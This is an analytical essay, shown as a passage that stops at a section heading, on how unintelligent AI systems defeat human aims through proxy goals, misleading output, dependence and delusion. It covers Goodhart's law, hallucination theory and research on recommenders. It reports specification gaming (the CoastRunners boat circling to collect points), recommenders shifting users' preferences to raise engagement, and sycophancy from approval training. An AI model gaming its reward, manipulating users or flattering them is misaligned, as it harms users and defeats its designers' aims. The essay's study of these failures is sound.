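# How unintelligent AI systems defeat human aims: proxy goals, misleading outputs, dependence and delusion

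## How a machine can defeat people's aims without outwitting them

A route planner works out the quickest way between two points from a stored map and an estimate of the traffic. Suppose the council closed a bridge this morning and the map does not yet show the closure. The planner directs a driver to the bridge and gives an arrival time to the minute, as it would if the bridge were open. The driver sees a "road closed" sign at the bridge but assumes the planner would have allowed for a real closure. He takes the sign for a leftover from last week's roadworks, drives on and loses half an hour. The planner caused this delay without being clever or hostile. It calculated the route correctly from an outdated map, and the driver trusted it over the sign.

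An artificial intelligence (AI) system can defeat people's purposes without being more intelligent than they are, as in the driver's case. It can pursue a measure that only resembles what people want, or it can mislead them. It can also weaken their habit of checking, or strengthen a false belief they already hold. Both crude and very capable programs can do this. Much of the public argument about AI concerns a different danger, a machine that surpasses human intelligence and escapes human control.

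### Competence without judgement

In *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), Michael Falk, who teaches eighteenth-century literature at the University of Kent, calls this kind of failure artificial stupidity. The term covers machines that apply concepts competently but cannot tell when those concepts fit. He contrasts it with Frankenstein Syndrome, a fearful fascination with superhuman agents that he traces to Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, in which the creature goes from total ignorance to literacy and cunning within months and leaves his maker powerless. Falk grants that superintelligence may be possible, but he objects that it takes up attention people should give to machines already in use, such as autopilots that keep planes on course while pilots lose their skill.

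His evidence for the claim about attention is weak. He cites bestselling books on superintelligence and the box-office record of Marvel films, which show what frightens readers and cinema audiences but not whether anyone neglected autopilots as a result. The philosophical part of the essay does not depend on this evidence.

That part begins with Immanuel Kant, who on Falk's reading distinguished two kinds of stupidity. Stupidity of understanding is lacking the concepts a situation calls for, and learning cures it. Stupidity of judgement is having the right concepts but misapplying them, by using them too strictly or outside their proper domain. Falk's example is a facial-recognition system that mistakes a picture on somebody's T-shirt for a face. Every concept a person or a machine acquires is another they can misapply, so greater understanding brings more room for bad judgement.

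Falk tests the idea on GoogLeNet, an image classifier that won the ImageNet recognition challenge in 2014. By his figure, it correctly identified the contents of 93.33 per cent of 150,000 pictures that were new to it. GoogLeNet passes each picture through layers of filters. Some filters respond to an edge or a patch, and deeper ones combine those responses into something like an eye or a dog's nose. The system then assigns the picture to one of 1,000 categories, such as koala. Falk adds some 5,000 filters to the 1,000 categories and credits GoogLeNet with about 6,000 concepts, so on his account it has plenty of understanding.

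A picture of anything outside the classifier's 1,000 categories still receives one of those 1,000 labels. Researchers have fooled classifiers of this type by pasting part of one photograph into another, by rotating the object, and by changing a few pixels too slightly for the eye to notice. Falk is troubled less by the system's narrow range than by its inability to detect where that range ends, which means it can give an absurd label with as much confidence as a correct one. GoogLeNet's designers guarded against one kind of rigidity by switching off a random 40 per cent of the filters at each training step, so that the network would not rely too heavily on any particular set. Falk replies that no such technique can teach a system when to use its concepts at all.

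Falk stretches the word "concept" when he applies it to a filter that responds to an edge. Some of the absurdity also comes from the task, which required a label from a fixed list for every picture. An engineer could add a rule that withholds the label when the scores are low, but this only helps if the system's scores drop on strange pictures, and Falk is worried about cases where the system still gives a confident answer.

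Don Norman, who writes on the design of everyday things, supplies the other half of the framework. A slip is a failure to do what one meant to do, and people usually catch it fast. A mistake is the choice of a wrong goal because one has understood the situation through the wrong concepts. Falk classes slips under understanding and mistakes under judgement. The match is not exact, since a driver who reaches for the indicator and sets off the wipers has made a slip but lacks no concept. Norman's remark about experts also applies to machines. He considers experts' mistakes especially dangerous because their diagnoses are intelligent even when wrong. A doctor who argues fluently for the wrong illness gives colleagues no reason to look again, and neither does a machine whose wrong answers read exactly like its right ones.

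### Four stories older than Frankenstein

If a classifier will never revolt, what harm can it do? Falk looks for answers in fiction that predates Shelley's novel.

In Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, the knight of justice, Artegall, has an iron servant called Talus, who thrashes lawbreakers with a flail and does nothing else. Talus obeys absolutely and so needs constant supervision. The lady knight Britomart has to stop him from levelling a city, and Artegall has to stop him from killing everyone in Ireland. But supervising Talus is work, and Artegall does less and less of it. He pities a captive named Munera and still lets Talus cut off her hands and feet. He sends Talus to deal with peasants he finds too base to touch. By the end, Talus roams the whole realm alone, handing out punishment. Artegall has given up exercising his office without Talus ever seizing it, a harm Falk calls replacement.

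In Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, a professor has a wooden frame, twenty feet square, filled with blocks on which he has pasted every word of the language. Forty pupils crank handles to shuffle the words. Thirty-six of them then search the lines for any three or four words that might form part of a sentence, and dictate these to the other four. The professor wants 500 of these frames, which would take 20,000 people to operate. Falk calls this oppression, and the oppressor is plainly the professor. He has counted the proportions of nouns, verbs and particles in books, mistakes this count for an understanding of language, and on that basis puts people to work for a device.

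The two stories by E.T.A. Hoffmann come closest to present worries. In one, a student, Nathanael, falls in love with Olimpia, a clockwork woman, largely because she listens. She never knits, yawns or looks out of the window while he talks, whereas his fiancée Clara criticises his poems. His friends call Olimpia a wooden puppet, but he cannot see it. When he learns the truth, he leaps to his death. In the other story, a fortune-telling automaton, the Talking Turk, gives answers that are mostly dry or empty. A few seem uncanny, but only after the questioner interprets them from his own standpoint. Falk attributes the Turk's hold over people to its mystery and to confirmation bias, people's habit of noticing whatever fits what they already believe. He calls the harm in both stories seduction. In the journal version, *Artificial stupidity*, Falk (2021) changed the list of harms from "replace,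 oppress or seduce" to "replace, enslave or delude".

Falk uses these stories to identify ways in which something obedient, inert or merely mechanical could do damage. In each, much of the damage depends on a human failing: Artegall's laziness, the professor's vanity, or Nathanael's wish for an uncritical listener. Stories cannot show that machines harm people in these ways, or how often.

### ELIZA

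The first well-known real case of people crediting a simple program with understanding came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) described a program that held typed conversations in English, and explained how it worked with the stated aim of removing the magic. The program scans a sentence for keywords, picks the highest-ranked one and applies its rules. One rule splits the sentence and another builds a reply from the parts. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program splits the sentence around "you" and "me", drops the opening, swaps the pronouns and adds a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It answers a sentence that begins "I am" with "How long have you been", followed by the rest of the user's words, whatever they mean. If it finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or returns to something the user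 typed earlier.

The best-known set of rules imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who lets the client lead and mostly reflects back what the client says. Weizenbaum had been looking for a conversation in which one party need not know anything, and he later joked that with ten more minutes' thought he might have come up with a bartender, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. If someone tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats," the speaker assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum saw that the speaker supplied this assumption, along with the background knowledge and insight that the speaker then credited to the other party.

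It is harder to say how deeply people were taken in. In Weizenbaum's famous anecdote, his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, typed a few sentences to it and asked him to leave the room. He told the story in 1967 and again in 1976, when he concluded that brief contact with a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". David Berry collects these passages in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) and gives some reasons for caution. The archive holds several versions of the sample dialogue that made ELIZA famous, and hand-edited records indicate that someone tidied it before publication. Berry's team has also discussed whether the unnamed woman in the dialogue might be a composite of several users.

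If accurate, the anecdote shows only that the secretary wanted privacy. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't suppose that the diary understands them. So "delusional" seems too strong a word for what Weizenbaum saw. His observations better fit the milder claim that people read far more understanding into a responsive program than it has, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect.

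*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) contends that Weizenbaum never intended the program as a chatbot, and his 1966 paper does propose using it for experiments on what people will believe about a machine. The 1966 paper also admits that one of the program's main objectives until then had been to conceal its lack of understanding, which bears directly on Falk's argument. A useful successor would instead have to reveal where its knowledge ended, so that the person typing could know what to correct. GoogLeNet, built half a century later, did not reveal this either.

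### Four mechanisms

The harms in these cases, real and fictional, come about in four ways, which can combine.

A proxy goal is a measurable target, such as clicks or approval, that a system pursues in place of what people want. The route planner's proxy is travel time on the stored map. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook examines a more troubling example, a video recommender trained to maximise users' watch time. Crook compares this measure with a person's higher-order goals, which people choose on reflection and pursue over time, such as health or a career. A system is adversarial towards a user if it behaves as if it were maximising a measure whose value depends on the user acting against those goals. An action x goes against a goal y when the person is less likely to reach y after x than after some reasonable alternative x′, or P(y | x) < P(y |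 x′). If a student who wants to pass an exam watches another hour of videos at midnight, the recommender can work against that goal without containing any representation of the exam.

The definition depends on the idea that people can act against their own interests. Crook rejects the economic view that people's choices directly reveal what they want, because it makes every uncoerced act satisfy the person's preferences by definition. On that view, the student preferred the videos, so watch time would not be a proxy.

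Chatbots are also trained on a proxy, human approval. A language model is a program that generates text after training on a great deal of other text. Developers usually follow this with approval training, in which they adjust the model to produce answers that people rate highly. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score or compare answers and the developer uses their preferences as the reward. Approval and accuracy often coincide. When they don't, the result can be sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Olimpia, who listens and never objects, is an extreme example.

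Misdirection occurs when false, overconfident or selectively true output leads a user to mistaken beliefs or misplaced effort. It requires no intent. The most familiar form in language models is hallucination, in which the model presents a plausible but false statement as fact. A summary can also mislead by omission, even if every sentence in it is correct.

Dependence is reliance that lasts until the user no longer checks the system, can no longer do the task alone, or finds it hard to stop. These three conditions have different remedies, and one person may have only one of them. The failure to check is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice over contrary evidence. People with this bias may also disregard smoke because an alarm hasn't sounded. The driver at the bridge showed automation bias that morning, and would have done so even on a first day with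 the planner. Designers hope for appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

In the broad sense used here, a delusion is a firmly held false belief that an AI system starts or strengthens. Psychiatrists define the word more narrowly. A person can be badly wrong about a chatbot's powers, or about a theory it praised, without being mentally ill.

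Suppose a man brings a chatbot his own theory of gravity. The chatbot was trained on approval, a proxy goal that has tilted its answers towards what people like to hear, so it misleads him by saying the theory is promising. After months of finding the chatbot useful, he has got out of the habit of asking anyone else, so nobody catches the error. In time he is certain. When a friend who teaches physics objects, he concludes that the friend is too conventional to understand him. The sequence is hard to reverse because he now judges new evidence by a false belief that the chatbot helped to build, so he would also resist a more accurate answer from the chatbot next week.

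The sequence can break at any point, because accurate answers often win high ratings, many users check the answers, and some friends are persuasive. Each mechanism also occurs without the others. A recommender can take up the evening of someone who has no false beliefs about it. An invented train time can mislead a first-time chatbot user. Pilots can lose their skill by relying on an autopilot that works perfectly, and the Turk's visitors form convictions from mostly empty answers.

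ELIZA and the recommender also show that people can misjudge machines in opposite directions. ELIZA's users saw a mind behind a few pronoun swaps. Crook worries that people fail to notice when a recommender really is pursuing a goal, and doing so effectively, because it lacks some of the cues by which humans recognise an agent, such as having a body and moving unprompted. Advice to stop treating machines like people is sensible for ELIZA, but it could make users of a recommender less wary than they should be.

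### How much of Falk's claim survives

Falk wrote in 2020 about systems that already existed: GoogLeNet from 2014, IBM's quiz-playing Watson from 2011, and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Today's systems are far more capable. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, told Smithsonian magazine that comparing ELIZA with a modern chatbot is like comparing the Wright brothers' plane with a 747. A current chatbot can describe a picture that fits no list of categories, and it can answer that it is unsure or ask what the user meant. Falk found these abilities missing, and although they are still unreliable, GoogLeNet no longer represents AI in general. His assurance that such a system will never rebel holds for a program that only labels pictures, but it gives no reason to expect the same of systems that plan and act for themselves.

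The four mechanisms do not depend on whether a system understands anything, because they concern what it puts out and what people do with it. The driver is just as late whether or not the planner understands roads. The stronger claim might still be defended with Bishop's (2021) argument, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, that computers cannot understand anything, however well they perform. Falk, by contrast, credits GoogLeNet with understanding and denies it only judgement.

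A machine can defeat a person's aims without being superior to that person. This narrower claim still stands, and I think it is the valuable one.

 Kant's point about concepts survives with it. A system that can discuss medicine, law and engineering has more places to misapply what it has learned than one that sorts photographs. This does not mean that it errs more often, and it may err far less. Its remaining errors may still be harder to catch, because they arrive in fluent prose on subjects that the user cannot check, and because a long run of good answers makes checking feel like a waste of time. A driver whose planner fails on one trip in ten keeps an eye on the signs. At one trip in a thousand, few would bother. That is a conjecture about behaviour, and it needs evidence. (Whether only superhuman systems could cause a catastrophe is a separate dispute.)

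The evidence comes in several kinds, each suited to different questions. A formal model shows what follows from stated assumptions, for instance that even a careful reasoner can be misled, but not how often those assumptions hold. Experiments can establish cause because the researcher decides who receives the bad advice, though most give volunteers short tasks with little at stake. Audits test what a system in everyday use produces in response to chosen inputs, and usually stop before anyone acts on the output. Chat logs and medical records document real harm, but they come mostly from cases that someone noticed and have no comparison group, so they seldom show whether a false belief began with the chatbot or was already developing. Official inquiries can compel testimony and reconstruct an accident minute by minute, including which warning a person saw and ignored, but they begin only after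 something has gone badly wrong and examine the thousands of uneventful days before it much less closely.

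## Theory of proxy goals: why pursuing an incomplete measure backfires

A news feed that ranks items by clicks can go wrong even with only three items. People click on an item partly because it is worth reading and partly because of a compulsive pull, created for example by a headline that withholds the one fact they want to know. Suppose an item's clicks are the sum of its worth and its pull, and the feed records only the sum.

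| Item | Value to the reader | Compulsive pull | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| C | −4 | 16 | 12 |

Given only A and B, the feed puts B first, and the reader gets a value of 5 instead of the 8 from A. When C is added, the feed puts it first, and the reader gets −4, which is worse than reading nothing. A random pick from all three would have given 3 on average. The feed did this damage by sorting a larger pool, which takes no intelligence.

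The people who chose clicks as the measure may have been careful. Suppose the pool also contains ten dull items, each with a value of 0 and a pull of 1. Clicks and value then have a positive correlation of about 0.3 across all thirteen items. An analyst who checked the whole pool would correctly conclude that popular items tend to be better, but C would still come first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a positive correlation between a measure and a goal does not imply that maximising the measure maximises the goal.

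### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. The familiar version of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later generalisation. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits it to Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that the slogan covers.

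Regressional Goodhart occurs because an imperfect measure M equals the goal G plus noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets a tall team that includes some poor players. If ability and noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, people who score 10 points above average on the measure are, on average, only 5 points above average in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact measure has this effect, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for a high score. Both claims can be true, because the discount corrects the coach's expectations but, if it is the same for everyone, doesn't change which players he picks.

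Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure outside the range where its link to the goal has been observed. A runner who gets fitter as she goes from ten miles a week to thirty may conclude that more miles always make her fitter, and injure herself at a hundred. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit, which are the winds that do the most damage.

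Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on a measure in a way that bypasses the goal or changes the link between them. For example, a teacher who changes pupils' marks raises the marks without teaching the pupils anything. This can happen even when the person understands the original relationship perfectly. An engineer with an accurate map of wind speeds can make it wrong by building so many windmills that they slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from chatbot training, where human approval is the proxy. If informative answers happen to be long, a system that selects for length produces longer answers that are no better.

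In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other aims exploits the measure. This is the only one of the four forms that requires deliberate exploitation. The usual example is a story that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the history as doubtful, but the logic is sound and applies to the feed. Publishers who learn that clicks bring readers will write more items like C, so in this case the people exploiting the measure are the publishers.

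El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal. They prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, or how often very large discrepancies occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a case in which optimisation stays useful. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, a very high score usually reflects a very good result. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the benefit shrinks and can turn into harm. Item C wins because of one extreme error, a pull of 16 when no other item's pull exceeds 5.

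### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

A designer may measure some things accurately and leave others out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when such an omission must lead to a bad outcome.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person gives a machine an objective that can include only J of these attributes, where J < L, and the machine increases that objective step by step for as long as it can. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits the possible states s of the world. C rises with every attribute, so all the attributes draw on shared resources, and when C(s) = 0, more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

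Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a named attribute and score higher, so the process would not have settled. The proof does not depend on how the machine searches or whether it understands anything.

An attribute's floor may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes the person's well-being below any given level. The floor of some omitted attribute must be low enough, and a sufficiently large move in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact for every u.) Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy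 the second condition. For instance, the more revenue a company has, the less another pound is worth compared with what it displaces.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose, for example, that the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and that none can fall below zero. As the machine shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, total utility rises from 16 to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The machine continues because the proxy score, the sum of revenue and engagement quality, is still rising.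 It stops when those two are at about 7 each and the other two are at zero. Total utility is then about 14, lower than at the start, although the proxy score has risen throughout, from 2 to 10 to about 14.

The theorems depend mainly on the assumption about shared resources. A feed gains no clicks by making its typeface illegible, so legibility is safe even though the objective omits it. But items in the feed compete for readers' attention, because a minute spent on one is not available for another. The theorems also assume that the machine pursues a fixed objective without limit. The remedies either let the objective change or limit how far the machine pursues it.

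One remedy is to make the machine leave unchanged every attribute that the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult, because the machine must avoid disturbing a large and unknown set of things, and the original problem was that the designer could not list them.

Alternatively, people can keep revising the objective. This fails in the worst case, where a machine might destroy any amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the best response is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume a machine that wastes nothing. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility that one more unit of it adds, divided by the resources that unit uses. If the designer names the attributes with the highest sensitivity, a small enough move is certain to help, and the designer can then choose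 again. In the example, revenue and engagement quality were the right attributes to name on the first day, when both were scarce, but not once all four attributes had reached 5. The guarantee holds only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not obstruct their revisions. A third scheme combines both remedies and reaches the best possible state, but it needs the assumptions of both.

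Lawyers and economists know a version of this method. Parties who cannot foresee everything may sign an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it later. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws this parallel explicitly. But renegotiation depends on noticing what has gone wrong, and designers who left well-being out of the goal because they could not measure it will also struggle to tell when it has become the scarcest thing in the system.

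### The boat that never finished the race

A well-known example of a bad proxy comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that bring reward. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

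Researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets the literal objective but misses the outcome its designers intended. DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which gives an agent some reward on the way to a goal because a reward that comes only at the end is hard to learn from. Shaping can change which strategy is best, but not if each reward equals the change in some measure of progress, because a boat that circles back to its starting point then gains nothing overall. In CoastRunners, however, the boat could earn reward from the same targets again on every lap.

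Even a small misplaced reward can keep an agent from its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that earns a reward M at its final goal, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn M again. If the designers also grant a twentieth of M for each step spent in an intermediate state, the agent earns the most by staying there forever. For example, if M is 100 and each trip to the goal takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal yields an average of 0.1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state yields 5. If each trip took only ten steps, the goal would yield 10 per step and the small error would do no harm, so the result depends heavily on how rare success is.

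In Falk's terms, the boat agent had competence without judgement. It timed its turns precisely, but nothing in its training distinguished a race from a way of collecting points.

### Making users easier to predict

In the click example, readers stay the same while the feed sorts items for them. Real readers change with what they read, which gives a recommender a second way to raise its score. If a company judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, accuracy improves when the predictions get better, but also when the users become more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer, but it is a form of cheating when the task was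 to predict people as they are.

Krueger and colleagues began with a guessing task. A program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess is always zero. The researchers set up the task so that a guess above 0.5 for one number stops the other from varying in the next round. Guessing high therefore makes the current prediction less accurate but the next one easier. A program that adjusted only to its latest error almost never guessed high. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and at intervals replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often came to guess high. None of the programs had to plan ahead for this to happen, because those that had guessed high earlier could score better at the time of selection and so be copied.

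The same thing happened in a toy news feed run by a very simple, one-layer neural network. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. The researchers compared ordinary training with selection among 20 copies every ten steps. Selection made the predictions accurate sooner and users' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the audience.

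The researchers built the drift into this toy world, so the experiment shows only that selection can speed it up and extend it. Selection increased the drift only in networks that were more than 60 per cent accurate, and reduced it in less accurate ones. Exploiting users in this way therefore required some competence, though a one-layer network was competent enough. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each copy between several separate worlds so that none could benefit from its own earlier sacrifice. This worked in the guessing task but not in the news feed.

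In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used simulated users to measure how such a shift might harm people. The simulated users' tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, and so engaged more. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement pushed nearly everyone towards one such taste. A recommender that maximised only immediate engagement pushed them the same way, but less far.

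The long-term recommender achieved an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues then scored the chosen items by the tastes users had at the start. By this standard the short-sighted recommender scored 1.99 and the long-term one −0.08, which means the long-term recommender was giving users things they would originally have considered worthless. People's tastes also change for good reasons, so the researchers repeated the comparison using the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations. The long-term recommender again did worse, scoring −1.09 against 2.01.

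When the researchers penalised the long-term recommender for moving users away from both sets of tastes, its score by the original tastes rose to 6.21 and engagement fell by nearly 30 per cent, to 5.28. The researchers call that loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would notice it.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they note that real settings may not reward it. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) report, also using simulated people, that simple learners can drastically change people's goals even when their influence is ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

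### Where the pressure comes from

One might object that a weak system cannot push any measure far enough to matter. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this objection rigorous in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under their conditions, when a system pursues a fixed objective defined over outcomes, simple or random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from extraordinary competence. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. A program that made random changes to a power grid's software would need considerable skill just to get one change accepted.

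The theorem concerns catastrophe, which Marklund and colleagues define as performance far below what an uninformed system could achieve. It does not rule out much smaller harms, such as a reader losing an evening to items like C. The objection also confuses a program's intelligence with how strongly it selects. The same sorting program selects more strongly from a larger pool. If compulsive pull follows a bell curve, the strongest pull among ten items is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, while among a million items it is nearly 5 above.

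Companies add further selection through A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and keep the version that scores better. They can then retrain their recommender on the clicks that the winning version produced. One test a week makes 52 rounds of selection a year, and each round resembles the step in which Krueger and colleagues copied their best learners. The staff who run the tests are intelligent, but they need not intend the result or even see it.

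A platform can misjudge what its users want even when its operators mean well. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims only to make its users happy but judges their happiness by their behaviour. The paper compares it to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would do no harm, because guests are less likely to eat more salad than they want to.

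Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, which happens with probability p, the user moves straight on to the next item. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. Once the reflective side wants to leave, the user still consumes p/(1 − p) more items on average before leaving. Suppose the user wants ten items, each worth 1.5, and the time spent on any item would be worth 1 elsewhere. With p at 0.5, the user consumes 11 items and has a net gain of 4. If the platform adopts a design that raises p to 0.8, the user consumes 14 items and the gain falls to 1, but an A/B test would count the design as a success because the session is longer.

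Better content could have produced the same 14 items. If p stays at 0.5 and the user now wants 13 items, the gain rises to 5.5. Session length alone cannot distinguish these cases. If p reaches 0.9, the user expects to be worse off for opening the app and stops opening it. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why heavy users sometimes quit abruptly after a long rise in use.

The objection does hold for gentle pressure. Suppose we use clicks only to discard items with fewer than five from the pool of thirteen. A random pick from the three that remain is worth 3 on average, against about 0.7 for the whole pool, so the same measure that put C at the top has more than quadrupled the reader's benefit. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed, utility also rose from 16 to 20 before it fell. OpenAI conceded in its account of the boat that imperfect proxies often work well, and Marklund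 and colleagues prove that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount yields valuable outcomes as well as averting catastrophe. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) trains the system to pursue the proxy while staying close to a reference pattern of behaviour, and reports that this outperforms earlier methods in realistic test scenarios.

Some measures fail under less selection pressure than others, and a company can't detect the failure from clicks alone, because clicks keep rising after value has begun to fall. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore recommends validating a proxy under the same selection pressure it will face in use. For a feed, this means using evidence other than clicks to check the top-ranked items after the sorting and the A/B tests. The company could, for example, ask a sample of readers the next day whether they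 were glad to have read those items.

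## Models of how a careful user is misled and stops checking

A reader can judge the next day whether an article was worth the time, but someone who asks a chatbot for a stranger's date of birth can't judge the answer this way, because a wrong date looks just like a right one. In the models of news feeds, users were harmed by their impulses or their drifting tastes. Even without these weaknesses, a user who reasons perfectly can become certain of something false, and one who sensibly weighs the effort of checking against the risk of error can have good reason to stop checking.

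### Why a language model guesses

Before post-training, which includes approval training, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Errors in the text are one source of the model's false statements, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would produce false statements even if everything in the text were true.

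A model trained to imitate text can make up birthdays. From thousands of biographies, it learns that a date follows the words "was born on", but no pattern in the text reveals the birthday of someone whose date never appears there. A good imitation still supplies a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The model could produce "I don't know" instead, but if biographies seldom include those words, a model that often produced them would be a worse imitation. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

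The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting true statements from false ones. Imagine a test that consists half of true statements from the training text and half of random but plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The rate at which the model writes falsehoods then has a lower limit:

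error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test. |V| is the number of valid statements, which for a single birthday is two, the right date and "I don't know". There are 364 false ones, so this correction is about 0.5 per cent. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of statements above the threshold under the model and in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because the model's predictions would improve if those probabilities were scaled to close the gap. When both corrections are small, a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must write some false ones.

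Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such facts are using a method from Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings and 20 were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. By the same reasoning, if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and models rarely get it wrong.

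The guaranteed error rate of 20 per cent is approximate because the full theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this term is roughly 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed rate to about 8 per cent. With 100 million examples, the guaranteed rate is about 18 per cent.

Rare facts do not account for every hallucination. Models are notorious for inventing books and articles, even though real ones tend to appear many times in training text, on publishers' pages and in other people's references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Letter counting is another exception. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two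 or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, probably because language models process text in chunks of several letters.

The theory also has to assume that true statements can be separated from false ones. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, counted a statement as true only if it was in the source text. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. The later proof assumes that statements have already been divided into valid ones and errors. This assumption is harmless for facts such as birthdays, but much less so for a contested diagnosis.

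A finished product can still avoid making false statements. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did sums and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would imitate human writing very poorly, with a large δ, but after pretraining nobody needs the model to imitate well. Post-training could move the model towards answering "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, and to some extent it has.

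### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

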